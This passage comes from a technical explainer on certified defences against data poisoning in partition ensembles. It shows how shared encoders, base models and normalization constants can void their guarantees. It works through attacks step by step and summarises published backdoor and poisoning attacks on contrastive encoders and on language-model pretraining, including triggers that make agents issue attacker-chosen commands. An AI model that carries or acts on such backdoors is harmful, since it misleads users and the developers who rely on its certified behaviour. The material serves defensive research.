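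All these calculations assume that the similarities Q stay fixed. Q depends on the encoder's features, so an inserted image that changes the encoder can change every term of the sum in every partition. In that case, knowing how many flips each sub-model withstands does not help.

### Two cluster centers instead of an encoder

SimCLR compares each image with the others in its training batch, so an inserted image affects how the encoder changes at that step, and every later step starts from the changed encoder. The final weights will almost certainly differ, if only slightly. Every sub-model uses those weights, so one inserted image may affect all k sub-models.

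Nobody can calculate by hand how one image affects a SimCLR encoder, but Levine and Feizi also tested a much simpler shared step, 2-means clustering, which picks two centers that minimize the total squared distance from each image to its nearer center. The task was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, using 13,007 training images and the same number of partitions, so each sub-model had one labeled image. A sub-model predicts its own image's label if that image and the test image are nearer to the same center, and the other label otherwise.

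The vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and each of those predictions had a radius of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. From the formula, that radius corresponds to a vote of 12,456 to 551. Levine and Feizi compare this with an earlier method, which certified fewer than 70% of the images, for at most 2,000 flips. The radius is so large because the clustering sorts the images into two groups without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is the 1s and which is the 7s. However, an attacker who can change images can change the groups instead of flipping labels.

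An example with numbers in place of images shows how. The training set has 500 points at 0, all of class 0, and 500 at 1, all of class 1. There are 1,001 partitions. The first 1,000 hold one point each, and the last is empty, so its sub-model abstains. The centers are 0 and 1. For a test point at 0, a sub-model with a training point at 0 predicts that point's label, and a sub-model with a training point at 1 predicts the opposite of that point's label. Both predictions are class 0, so the vote is 1,000 to 0, and the formula gives a radius of 500.

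Now the attacker inserts one point at 20, with label 0, into the empty partition. The clustering has two options:

- It can keep the zeros and ones apart and group the new point with the ones. The total squared distance is (500/501) × 19², or about 360.
- It can merge the zeros and ones around a center at 0.5 and give the new point a center of its own. The total is 1,000 × 0.5², or 250.

The second total is smaller, so one center is placed at the new point. The test point at 0 now belongs to the same group as all 1,000 original points, and each of their sub-models predicts its own point's label, so 500 vote for class 0 and 500 for class 1. The new sub-model's point lies in the other group, so it predicts class 1, the opposite of its point's label, and class 1 wins by 501 to 500.

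One edit overturned a prediction with a nominal radius of 500, so the certificate was false. Most of the votes changed because the edit moved the shared centers. If the centers had stayed at 0 and 1, the same point would have changed the vote only to 1,000 to 1.

Limits on the inputs make this attack harder. The inserted point captures a center only if it lies beyond about 16.8. If no value may exceed 5, the attacker needs 17 points at 5, still far fewer than 500. If all values must lie between 0 and 1, no inserted point can be an outlier and the attack fails. Pixel values are limited in this way, and one odd image among 13,007 is unlikely to capture a center.

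But inputs near the boundary between the groups are still vulnerable. A test point at 0.4998 is slightly nearer to 0 than to 1, so the vote is again 1,000 to 0 for class 0. The attacker inserts a point at 0.51 with label 1. It joins the group of ones and lowers that group's center to about 0.9990, which moves the boundary from 0.5 to about 0.4995. The test point is now on the other side, so every sub-model changes its prediction and class 1 wins by 1,001 to 0. No value has left the permitted range, and no training point has changed groups. Before the attack, the test point at 0.4998 had the same unanimous vote as the one at 0, so the vote counts could not be used to tell which was vulnerable.

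### Attacks on self-supervised encoders

Real encoders are harder to analyse, but researchers have been poisoning them since 2021. The attacker usually plants a backdoor in the encoder to target classifiers later trained on its features.

The smallest attack, in Carlini and Terzis's *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), targeted CLIP-style encoders, which learn to give an image and its caption similar features. The attack paired one chosen image with captions that described something else. Three such pairs among 3 million made the model assign that image to the attacker's class in 40% of trials. A backdoor that worked on any image with a small patch took 300 pairs and succeeded about half the time.

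Three edits are well within the radii that partition ensembles report. Carlini and Terzis also trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features, using 50,000 unpoisoned ImageNet images. Under the single-image attack, this classifier was vulnerable whenever the original model was. Sub-models that shared such an encoder would probably fail together. SS-DPA's encoders, however, use no text. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026), one of several works that separate the two cases, compares altering captions to altering labels and describes it as easier than poisoning an encoder through images alone.

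In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) poisoned encoders trained on images alone, without labels. They pasted a small coloured square onto about 650 images of one target class, which made up half of that class and 0.5% of a 100-class ImageNet subset. After training each encoder, they trained a linear classifier on its features using clean labeled images. They then tested the classifiers on nearly 5,000 images from other classes with the square added. With encoders trained by BYOL, a method related to SimCLR, the classifier assigned an average of 1,442 of these images to the target class, compared with 15 for a clean encoder. The poisoning did not reduce accuracy on images without the square.

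The backdoor came entirely from the encoder, since the images and labels used to train the classifier were all clean, as they would be in nearly all the partitions of an ensemble under attack.

RotNet was barely affected, with 63 such errors against 49 for a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues think the attack works because methods like BYOL train the encoder to give two variants of the same image similar features. The square looks almost the same in both variants, so it is easy to learn, and it appears only with the target class. RotNet doesn't compare variants. The result is somewhat reassuring for SS-DPA on digits, which uses RotNet, but an attack designed for BYOL provides little evidence of what an attack designed for RotNet could do. RotNet's features were also much worse, at 20% accuracy against 60% for BYOL.

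CTRL, an attack on SimCLR and CIFAR-10, is the closest match to SS-DPA's photograph experiments. Li, Pang and colleagues presented it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022). They noticed that random cropping often removes or distorts a pasted patch, so their trigger is a faint repeating pattern in the colours of the whole image, which survives cropping and is invisible to people. The attacker adds this pattern to images of the target class.

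Their explanation starts from a simplified model in which an image x with trigger r has the features (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where f is the encoder and α is a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the similarity between two variants of the triggered image, x\* and x\*⁺, which is

$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right)$$

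The first two terms match the image with itself and the trigger with itself. The last term matches the trigger with the image, so the encoder learns to produce similar features for the trigger and the target class. Any classifier trained on these features is likely to confuse the two.

With 1% of the training images poisoned, the model classified 85.3% of triggered test images as the target class, and its accuracy on clean images was 80.5%. The patch attack had a success rate of 33.2% in the same test.

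Later attacks have had lower requirements. The 2025 attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* uses at most about 0.5% of the data and assumes no knowledge of the network or the training settings. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) covers similar attacks on graphs and on federated training, and *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) applies the idea to models that group images without labels.

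These results show that poisoned images can corrupt an encoder and every classifier built on it, but not that a few images are enough. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, which counts as 500 edits if the attacker inserts them and 1,000 if the attacker alters existing ones. With 1,000 partitions, the formula cannot give a radius above 500, and SS-DPA's median was 392. Saha and colleagues found that their attack had almost no effect at 0.05%, or about 65 images. Most of the nominal radii for encoders trained on images alone are therefore unsupported, but the published attacks use too many images to disprove them.

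No published attack appears to target a partition ensemble through a shared encoder. Gosch and colleagues describe designing attacks for partition ensembles of any kind as an open problem. They added and removed links chosen to mislead a single network, which had little effect on an ensemble with 800 partitions. An attack designed for the ensemble would have to account for how hundreds of separately trained sub-models respond. A shared encoder could make this easier, since corrupting that one network may be enough.

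### Keeping the learning inside each partition

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean images. Saha and colleagues did this with clean images amounting to a quarter of the dataset. The number of images misclassified as the target class fell from 1,683 to 38, and accuracy dropped from 50.1% to 44.6%. The method requires images the defender already knows are clean, and it provides no certificate.

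The defender can restore the guarantee against inserted images by training a separate encoder on each partition. Each encoder then depends only on its own partition, so DPA's original theorem applies. This need not take much more computation. With 250 partitions, each encoder trains on 1/250 of the images, so one pass over the data by all of them takes about as much computation as one pass by a single shared encoder.

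Training a separate encoder on each partition lowers the quality of the features. On CIFAR-10, each of the 250 encoders would train on only 200 images, the same 200 from which a plain DPA sub-model already learns its features. There seems to be no published measurement of how much a local encoder would add. It is more useful when unlabeled images are plentiful. With 50,000 labeled images, 5 million unlabeled ones and 50 partitions, each encoder could train on about 100,000 images, provided a hash function assigns the unlabeled images to partitions too.

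A compromise is to share each encoder among a few partitions. Suppose a defender with 250 partitions puts them into 50 groups of five and trains one encoder on the images of each group. An inserted or deleted image can change the five sub-models in its group, while a flipped label still changes only one. By the same counting argument as before, the prediction is safe against a label flips combined with b insertions or deletions as long as

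$$a + 5b \le \rho(x)$$

where ρ(x) is the radius from the vote. With ρ(x) = 100, that allows 100 flips, or 20 insertions, or 50 flips and 10 insertions. The hash function has to assign each image from its own pixels, without using its position in a sorted list. If attackers are as likely to insert images as to flip labels, grouping has no advantage, because the ceiling of 25 insertions is the same as for 50 ordinary partitions. It could pay off when wrong labels are the main worry and planted images a lesser one.

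In the networks of linked documents that Gosch and colleagues used, splitting the labels into 80 partitions left only about ten per partition. They then generated more labels separately within each partition, in three steps.

The first step spreads the known labels along the links. Each document gets a score for every class, and a row in the matrix S holds the scores of one document. The method repeatedly computes

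$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha \tilde{A} S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha) Y$$

where Y contains the partition's own labels, Ã is a scaled table of which documents link to which, and α, usually 0.9, sets how much a document's scores depend on its neighbours. For each class, the 50 documents with the highest scores receive that class as a pseudo-label, a label that the method has guessed. Next, a network trains on the real labels and pseudo-labels together, and its most confident predictions become further pseudo-labels. The sub-model then trains on everything collected so far.

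A wrong or poisoned label can produce many wrong pseudo-labels, but they all stay in the same partition, so flipping one label still changes at most one vote. With 80 partitions, the method raised the ensemble's accuracy from about 40% to nearly that of a single network. Across the experiments, it typically raised accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

On Cora-ML, the extra steps nearly tripled the training time. Each partition took 6.4 seconds, and ordinary training made up 36% of that. When the attacker changes links instead of labels, each partition has to guess missing links, which takes much longer. On a network of 169,343 papers, it took 68 seconds per partition, about 15 times as long as ordinary training. The guesses also rely on linked documents usually belonging to the same class. In tests on artificial networks, the method began to help when at least 60% of links joined documents of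 the same class.

Applying this method to photographs would require unlabeled images in each partition, but CIFAR-10's training images all have labels. Each sub-model also still has access to the text features of all the documents, including those outside its partition, so the certificates do not cover an attacker who can rewrite a document.

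## Encoders and base models trained on outside data

A defender who wants good features but cannot trust the training images can download an encoder that someone else trained on other data. Every sub-model then starts from this encoder and learns only from its own partition. For text, the defender starts from a base model, which is a language model already trained on a large corpus, and adapts it to a task. Edits to the defender's dataset cannot change the downloaded model, so it is a constant in the theorem.

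### What the certificate then covers

Let W be the outside data and g(W) the model trained on it. The ensemble's prediction on an input x depends on the defender's training set T and on g(W), so write it as F(T, g(W), x). A certificate with radius r proves that

$$F(U,\, g(W),\, x) = F(T,\, g(W),\, x) \quad \text{for every } U \text{ with } |T \ominus U| \le r$$

The guarantee assumes that W is fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who can change W. A single edit to W may change all k sub-models.

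The proof holds even if g(W) is poisoned or inaccurate, as long as the defender would use the same g(W) with U as with T. But if g(W) is poisoned, the certified prediction may be the one the attacker wanted.

In the extreme case, a defender could skip training on the partitions and let 500 identical copies of the base model vote. The copies would agree on every input, so every prediction would have a radius of 249 or 250. These certificates would be true because the copies don't use the data that the certificates cover, but every prediction would depend entirely on the outside base model.

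### Image classifiers built on CLIP

The gains from an outside encoder were already large in 2022. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) used a CLIP encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. They combined it with bagging, a relative of partition aggregation in which each sub-model trains on a small random sample of the data. They tested the combination on STL10, which has 5,000 labeled training photographs in ten classes.

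| Sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Average certified size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | 35.2% | 1.3 |
| Deep network trained from scratch | 55.9% | 2.8 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 97.9% | 68.8 |

The last column is the number of training images that an attacker can add, delete or alter without changing the prediction, averaged over the correctly classified test images. An altered image counts as one change here. Training only a linear classifier on fixed features is called linear probing. Adjusting the encoder too gave similar results but took much more computation. Doing so wouldn't cause a leak, because each sub-model adjusts its own copy of the encoder.

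Liu and colleagues assume that nobody attacked the encoder. They acknowledge that attackers can poison encoders but treat the problem as out of scope. The average of 68.8 therefore refers only to changes among the 5,000 STL10 photographs, and the guarantee does not cover changes to the 400 million captioned images.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP with far fewer labels. Its classifier, LeFCert, chooses among five classes with ten labeled images each, without partitions or voting. For each class, it measures the distance from the test image's features to those of each labeled image and drops the four largest and four smallest distances. It then adds a term based on the distance between the test image's features and CLIP's features for a caption that names the class, and picks the class with the lowest total.

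Dropping the extremes limits how far a few bad images can shift the average. Suppose the ten distances for a class are 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.40. The middle two average 0.27. An attacker who replaces the three closest images with very distant ones makes 0.33 and 0.35 the middle pair, which raises the average to 0.34, the most that three replacements can produce. LeFCert also computes such limits for the caption term. It certifies the prediction if the winning class stays ahead however the attacker divides the altered images among the classes.

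In a test of only 50 images from CIFAR-FS, a collection of small photographs, LeFCert correctly classified and certified 48 (96%) against three altered images, compared with 30 (60%) for DPA. Both fell to zero against five altered images.

Much of LeFCert's advantage comes from the captions. Without the caption term, it reduces to FCert, an earlier method that reached 72% in the same test. Under the threat model, the attacker can alter the labeled images but not CLIP, so giving weight to the captions shifts part of the decision from those images to CLIP.

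### Language models that vote on each token

Ghitu and Wicker call their extension to language models Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA). A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In TPA, the sub-models vote on the next token and all continue from the winner, so they must share a vocabulary. The radius for a passage is the smallest radius of any token in it.

With some 50,000 possible tokens, many changes are harmless, so TPA distinguishes between two guarantees. Stability means the token stays the same, and DPA's formula covers it. Validity means the attacker cannot produce one particular harmful token. Suppose 20 sub-models give 10 votes to token A, 7 to B, 2 to C and 1 to a harmful token H. Two changed votes can make B win. To make H win, the attacker has to take votes from both A and B. Five changed votes produce a three-way tie at 6, and a sixth gives H the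 lead with 7. If H loses ties, the prediction is stable against one edit but valid against five.

The largest test concerned tool calling, in which a language model picks a program to run for the user. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples among 500 partitions and adapted a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with a billion parameters, on each partition of 100. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The median validity radius was 249 edits, almost the maximum, and the ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model alone.

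Running 500 sub-models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer. Adapting only the last three of the 16 layers made answers up to six times faster, presumably because the sub-models can share the computation for the other 13, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

The frozen layers come from the base model and are the same whatever the 50,000 examples contain, so they do not cause a leak. The guarantee is as valid as before, but smaller. The likelier explanation is that a sub-model that can adjust only three layers learns less from its 100 examples, so the sub-models disagree more often. In a contest between two tools, a radius of 163 corresponds to a vote of about 413 to 87.

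A second test trained models to refuse harmful requests using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. With 20 partitions, a single prompt's stability can be certified against at most nine edits. For the base model OLMo-1B, the first token was stable against one edit for 94.6% of prompts and against nine edits for 45.5%. The stable opening of an answer averaged 6.1 tokens against one edit and half a token against nine. Validity lasted longer, for about 21 tokens against one edit and 9 tokens against nine.

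Ghitu and Wicker state that these certificates cover only manipulation of the preference data. They take the base model as given. Their review of attacks includes poisoned pretraining data, which the certificates do not address.

They also attacked the ensembles by altering about 10% of the preference data so that models would bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger question. The ensemble did better than a single model in every comparison. In the most successful attack on OLMo-1B, mentions of the subject rose by 48.9 percentage points for a single model and by 5.7 for the ensemble.

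The theorem cannot explain this improvement, because ten percent of the data is far more than nine edits and, spread over 20 partitions, almost certainly poisons all of them. Part of the improvement may come from shorter training. Each sub-model received 250 training steps and the single model 5,000, to keep the total computation equal, so the sub-models may have learned the trigger less well. Attacking one sub-model on its own would show how much the voting contributes. The test also gives no evidence about a poisoned base model, since the attack altered only the preference data.

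### Whether an attacker can reach the outside data

Anyone can write on the web, but much of what people write there never enters a training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on public web pages. They simulated the posting, to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality:

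$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wants to plant the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. But 250 comments might not be enough, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words and those documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The estimate also depends on a single filtering pipeline and does not account for sites that block automated posts.

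Image collections may be easier to tamper with. Many are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve new content to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. This is about 40,000 images. Carlini and Terzis needed the same share for their patch backdoor. OpenAI trained its CLIP model on a different collection, so the $60 figure does not directly apply to the encoder that Liu and colleagues used.

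### Whether a backdoor survives adaptation

A poisoned base model threatens the ensemble only if the backdoor survives training on clean partitions. Souly and colleagues left open whether their backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with models that run commands on a computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned, then gave them three stages of clean training. The second stage used HH-RLHF, the preference data also used in TPA's alignment test.

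The model answered each prompt containing the trigger 32 times, and the attack counted as successful if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The smallest model's final success rate was 13.1%. An artificial trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model, and on 1.4% when the corpus contained 2,500 poisoned documents.

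Graf and colleagues found that the effects of poisoning persisted much less. Their poison had no trigger and made models favour one company over a rival. When it made up 0.1% of the tokens, it shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. The share of the shift that survived fell as models grew, from about 40% at the smallest size to under 15% at the two largest.

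The trigger may account for the opposite trends, though the two experiments also measured success in very different ways. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct the response to it, but is more likely to change a general preference. For a partition ensemble, the triggered backdoor is more worrying because the ensemble can behave normally in every test that lacks the trigger.

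Splitting the data may help a backdoor survive, because each sub-model receives little clean training. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data weakened one backdoor slowly, over at least 1,700 steps. The sub-models in TPA's alignment test trained for 250 steps, though the training was of a different kind.

### How one backdoor wins the vote

Every sub-model inherits the backdoor, but if only a few respond to the trigger on a given prompt, the others outvote them. A success rate based on the best of 32 attempts does not show how many would respond. But if the trigger makes the attacker's token by far the most likely one in the base model, and training on 100 clean examples barely changes that, most sub-models will output that token and it will win the vote.

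Suppose 470 of 500 sub-models normally choose the right tool. With the trigger in the prompt, 480 choose the attacker's tool and 20 choose the right one. The lead is 460 votes, so by Ghitu and Wicker's condition the malicious call is stable against 229 edits to the fine-tuning data. The certificate is correct, but a user who takes a large radius as a sign of safety would trust this call more than many harmless ones.

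### When the two datasets overlap

W and T are no longer separate if the same material enters both. An attacker who alters a web page before anyone collects it may change the base model and one partition with a single edit. Dates can sometimes rule this out. For example, the tool-calling dataset in TPA's test appeared in October 2025, about six months after the base model. But HH-RLHF, from 2022, is older than all three base models that Ghitu and Wicker trained on it, so the models' pretraining data may include some of it.

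A variant of LeFCert has a similar problem. It passes each image through a denoising network before CLIP encodes it, to certify against attackers who make only small changes to the images. For CIFAR-FS, Lai and colleagues trained this network on CIFAR-FS itself. If its training set included images that the attacker may alter, one altered image could change the network and therefore the features of every image.

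Differential privacy researchers have debated the same practice, since they also use models pretrained on "public" data. *Position* (2022) argues that the supposedly private benchmark datasets are often no more sensitive than the public data and closely resemble it. Pretraining helps less when the two differ, as they may with medical records. The objection also applies to poisoning certificates. STL10 contains everyday photographs like those common on the web, so a hospital that used CLIP on its scans could expect a smaller gain than the increase from 2.8 to 68.8.

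### Trusting a model that predates the attack

A certificate can still rely on an outside model if its threat model assumes that the attacker did not influence that model. This assumption is easiest to defend when the model is older than the attack. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) gives a formal basis for such claims about timing. It assigns each sample a birth date, the time when it became available for collection, and assumes that attackers cannot backdate samples. It defines the earliness of an attack as the time from its first poisoned sample to the end of data collection.

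If collection ends in month 30 and the base model's data ended in month 10, the defender has to assume an earliness of at most 20 months to rule out poisoning of the base model. Under that assumption, the attack began in month 11 or later, so no edits to W could have affected the base model, however many there were. The number of edits to T must still be within the radius from the vote.

For collections of web addresses, the relevant date is the download date, because an address listed in 2021 may serve a picture that an attacker uploaded in 2024.

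Checking dates cannot rule out an earlier attacker who had no particular victim in mind. The attack by Hu and colleagues requires no knowledge of how a developer will later train the model, so a popular base model could already be poisoned when the defender downloads it. An accurate claim would name the model version and state only that, given this model, r edits to the later training data cannot change the prediction.

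To avoid relying on one base model, a defender can divide the partitions among several. If 500 sub-models are split evenly among five base models, a backdoor in one base model can change at most 100 votes. A vote of 470 to 30 would then withstand a fully corrupted base model and 119 edits to the partitions, because 219 changed votes would reduce the lead of 440 by only 438. But the base models also need separate training data. According to Graf and colleagues, one public web archive, Common Crawl, supplies 97% of the documents available for the training collection Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. One poisoned page could therefore enter the training data of all five base models.

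## Normalization constants, dataset counts and sorted positions

Many pipelines share something much smaller than an encoder or a base model. Before training a network, engineers usually normalize each feature, subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Normalizing colour photographs takes only six numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of the red, green and blue channels. If the defender computes them from the whole training set, every sub-model depends on every image.

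Levine and Feizi found this leak in code they had taken from earlier work. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) introduced RotNet in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* and tested how much it helps when labels are scarce. They trained an encoder on all the CIFAR-10 images, then trained classifiers on its features with between 20 and 5,000 labeled images per class. RotNet did better than an ordinary network trained on the labeled images alone when there were fewer than 1,000 per class. But the code for the ordinary network normalized even a small subset with constants from the entire training set. Levine and Feizi used that network for their sub-models. In a footnote, they call the normalization a minor error and correct it by computing the constants on each subset.

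The error mattered little in the original comparison, because slightly better normalization constants barely help a network trained on 20 images per class, but in a partition ensemble it would have removed the basis for every certificate.

### Why a tiny change matters

Inserting one photograph typically moves the shared constants by only a few millionths, but that changes the normalized value of almost every pixel in every partition.

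Training can magnify such differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) repeatedly trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10. They fixed all randomness and changed only one initial weight in each run, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. On average, two of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% for networks with completely different initial weights. On handwritten digits, the smallest possible change still caused disagreement on 0.3% of images. Altered constants are present from the first step of training, and networks are most sensitive early in training, with the effect of a small perturbation diminishing rapidly after that, according to Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) in *The Butterfly Effect*.

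Summers and Dinneen changed weights, not pixel values, but they argue that any change to the weights will cause at least this much variation. Linear models were an exception, with no changes in their test predictions. That is only partly reassuring for ensembles of linear classifiers, because changing the normalization constants alters the training data as well as the starting point. The best linear classifier therefore moves slightly, and an input close to its boundary may change class.

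Suppose 27 of 50 sub-models choose class A and 23 choose B, and A wins ties, so the formula gives a radius of 2. If a small change in the normalization constants flips each vote independently with a probability of 10%, A drops to 24 votes or fewer, and loses, about 16% of the time. An attacker who can train the sub-models in advance could try a few dozen harmless-looking images and insert one that makes A lose. This calculation is rough because real votes do not flip independently, but a certificate would have to rule this attack out.

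### One extreme value in a table

With tables, the change need not be tiny. Take a column of 9,999 values between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5. If the attacker inserts a record with the value v, the mean m and variance σ² of n values become

$$m' = m + \frac{v-m}{n+1}, \qquad \sigma'^2 = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,(v-m)^2$$

With v = 1,000,000, the mean rises to about 100.5 and the standard deviation to about 10,000. Normalization maps a clean value of 0 to −0.01005 and a clean value of 1 to −0.00995, so all the clean values, in every partition, lie within about 0.0001 of each other. If they were evenly spread, their normalized values previously ran from −1.73 to 1.73.

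As with the blood readings earlier, a sub-model may no longer be able to learn from the column. A linear model trained by gradient descent learns to use a column at a speed proportional to 1/σ². Here σ has grown by a factor of about 35,000, so learning is more than a billion times slower at the same learning rate. The sub-models in effect cannot use the column, and any certificate for an input whose class depends on it is likely to be false.

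Real tables contain extreme values even when nobody attacks them, so a planted outlier may not look unusual. scikit-learn's documentation page *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers* uses Californian housing data in which median income and average occupancy both include very large outliers. According to the page, such outliers can make many models less accurate.

Scaling by the median and quartiles limits the damage but does not restore the proof. If the 9,999 values are evenly spread, one inserted record still moves the median by about 0.00005. The median brightness in the earlier example stayed the same only because many images had the same whole-number brightness.

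The limit that Hu and colleagues calculated for how far normalization can move the other records depends on the spread of the data. For n records of length at most 1, it is

$$\Delta_2 = \frac{2}{n\,\sigma_{\min}^3} + \frac{2}{n\,\sigma_{\min}}$$

where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation that any feature has in any dataset under consideration. With 50,000 records and σ_min = 0.25, the limit is about 0.003. With σ_min = 0.01 it is 40, which is useless. A nearly constant column is dangerous even when no value can be extreme, since dividing by a small number magnifies every change.

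### Rounding the constants

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a few edits can move their averages only slightly. A defender can therefore keep the shared constants exactly the same by rounding them.

Scale the pixels to lie between 0 and 1, and let μ be the mean of one colour channel over n images of equal size. Each edit adds or removes an image whose own mean differs from μ by at most 1, and at least n − r images remain after r edits. Therefore

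$$|\mu(U) - \mu(T)| \le \frac{r}{n-r} \quad \text{for every } U \text{ with } |T \ominus U| \le r$$

DPA's median radius on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions is nine edits. For n = 50,000 and r = 9, the limit is 9/49,991, or about 0.00018. The step between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary 256-level image file is more than 20 times as large.

The same reasoning applies to the variance, because a pixel's squared distance from the old mean also lies between 0 and 1. Nine edits change the variance by at most about 0.00018. The change in the standard deviation is the change in the variance divided by the sum of the old and new standard deviations. For CIFAR-10 that sum is at least 0.48, so the standard deviation changes by less than 0.0004.

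The table uses the five-digit values from *For cifar dataset how was the stats array calculated*, a thread on the fast.ai forum. Other people's calculations from the 50,000 training images agree with these values to four decimals. A value rounded to two decimals changes only if the exact value crosses a midpoint such as 0.445 or 0.495.

| Constant | Value | Rounded | Distance to the nearest boundary | Limit on the change from nine edits |
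|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, red | 0.49140 | 0.49 | 0.0036 | 0.0002 |
| Mean, green | 0.48216 | 0.48 | 0.0028 | 0.0002 |
| Mean, blue | 0.44653 | 0.45 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Standard deviation, red | 0.24703 | 0.25 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |
| Standard deviation, green | 0.24349 | 0.24 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
| Standard deviation, blue | 0.26159 | 0.26 | 0.0034 | 0.0004 |

No attack of nine edits can change any of the six rounded constants, so the original theorem applies.

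The green standard deviation is the closest to changing. Solving the same inequalities for r shows that even 36 edits cannot move it to 0.245, and the other constants would take more edits to change. With 50 partitions, no radius exceeds 25, so the rounding never reduces a certificate. With 250 partitions, a few images might have a radius above 36, and the defender would have to lower those radii to 36 or prove a tighter limit.

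Rounding to three decimals would not work because the blue mean lies only 0.00003 above the rounding boundary at 0.4465, so five nearly black images would lower the rounded value from 0.447 to 0.446. The defender could still list both values and train a full set of sub-models for each, as in the method for reachable outputs, but this doubles the number of sub-models to train for every constant that might change.

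The number of decimals must not depend on the data either. Suppose a defender tries three decimals, finds a constant too close to a boundary, and switches to two. On a slightly different training set, the same defender might have stayed with three. The choice of precision would then be a shared output, with the same problem as the constants. It is safer to fix two decimals before looking at the data and accept a smaller radius when a constant falls near a boundary.

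Rounding alone does not protect the table column, whose mean jumped from 0.5 to 100.5. But if the defender first replaces every value above 1 with 1 and every value below 0 with 0, the bound for pixels applies. The mean of 0.5 is 0.005 from the nearest rounding boundary, and up to 49 edits cannot move it that far. The defender must check the standard deviation separately, and must set the limits of 0 and 1 from knowledge of what the column measures, because the largest value in the dataset is itself a shared output.

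### Local constants and fixed constants

Constants computed separately on each partition, as Levine and Feizi do, require no check. This also works for unbounded columns, because a value of 1,000,000 can damage only the partition it lands in. At test time, each sub-model must normalize the input with its own constants.

Constants computed from a single partition have some random error. A channel's standard deviation is about 0.25, so the mean of a random partition of 1,000 images typically differs from the overall mean by no more than 0.25/√1,000, or 0.008. With 50 images, this rises to 0.035, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Very small partitions of tabular data have a worse problem. If only one record in 1,000 has a particular property, about 95% of partitions of 50 records contain no such record. The column for that property is then constant and its standard deviation is 0, so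 the defender needs a fixed rule to avoid dividing by zero.

A defender can also choose constants without using the data, such as 0.5 for all six, which maps pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. Or the defender can copy published values. Opacus' *building image classifier*, a tutorial for a library that trains models with differential privacy, treats the CIFAR-10 constants as "assumed to be known" and notes that a user could otherwise use a little of the privacy budget to compute them.

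The tutorial's standard deviations are 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010, 18% to 23% below those in the table above. As with an outside encoder, this inaccuracy does not affect a certificate as long as the defender would keep the same constants after an attack.

Fixed constants are the simplest choice for photographs. Constants computed from each partition suit tables whose values have no natural limits, as long as the partitions aren't tiny. Rounding is useful when the partitions are too small to give reliable constants and nobody knows good values in advance.

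### Assigning samples by sorted position

Normalization changes the numbers inside a partition. Other shared steps change which samples a partition contains.

SS-DPA assigns the image in position j of its sorted list to partition j modulo k. Flipping labels does not change the order, but inserting or deleting an image can shift the positions of other images.

The table shows the ten numbers 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, split into five partitions by position, before and after an attack that inserts either 5 or 55.

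| Partition | Before | After inserting 5 | After inserting 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 60 | 5, 50, 100 | 10, 55, 100 |
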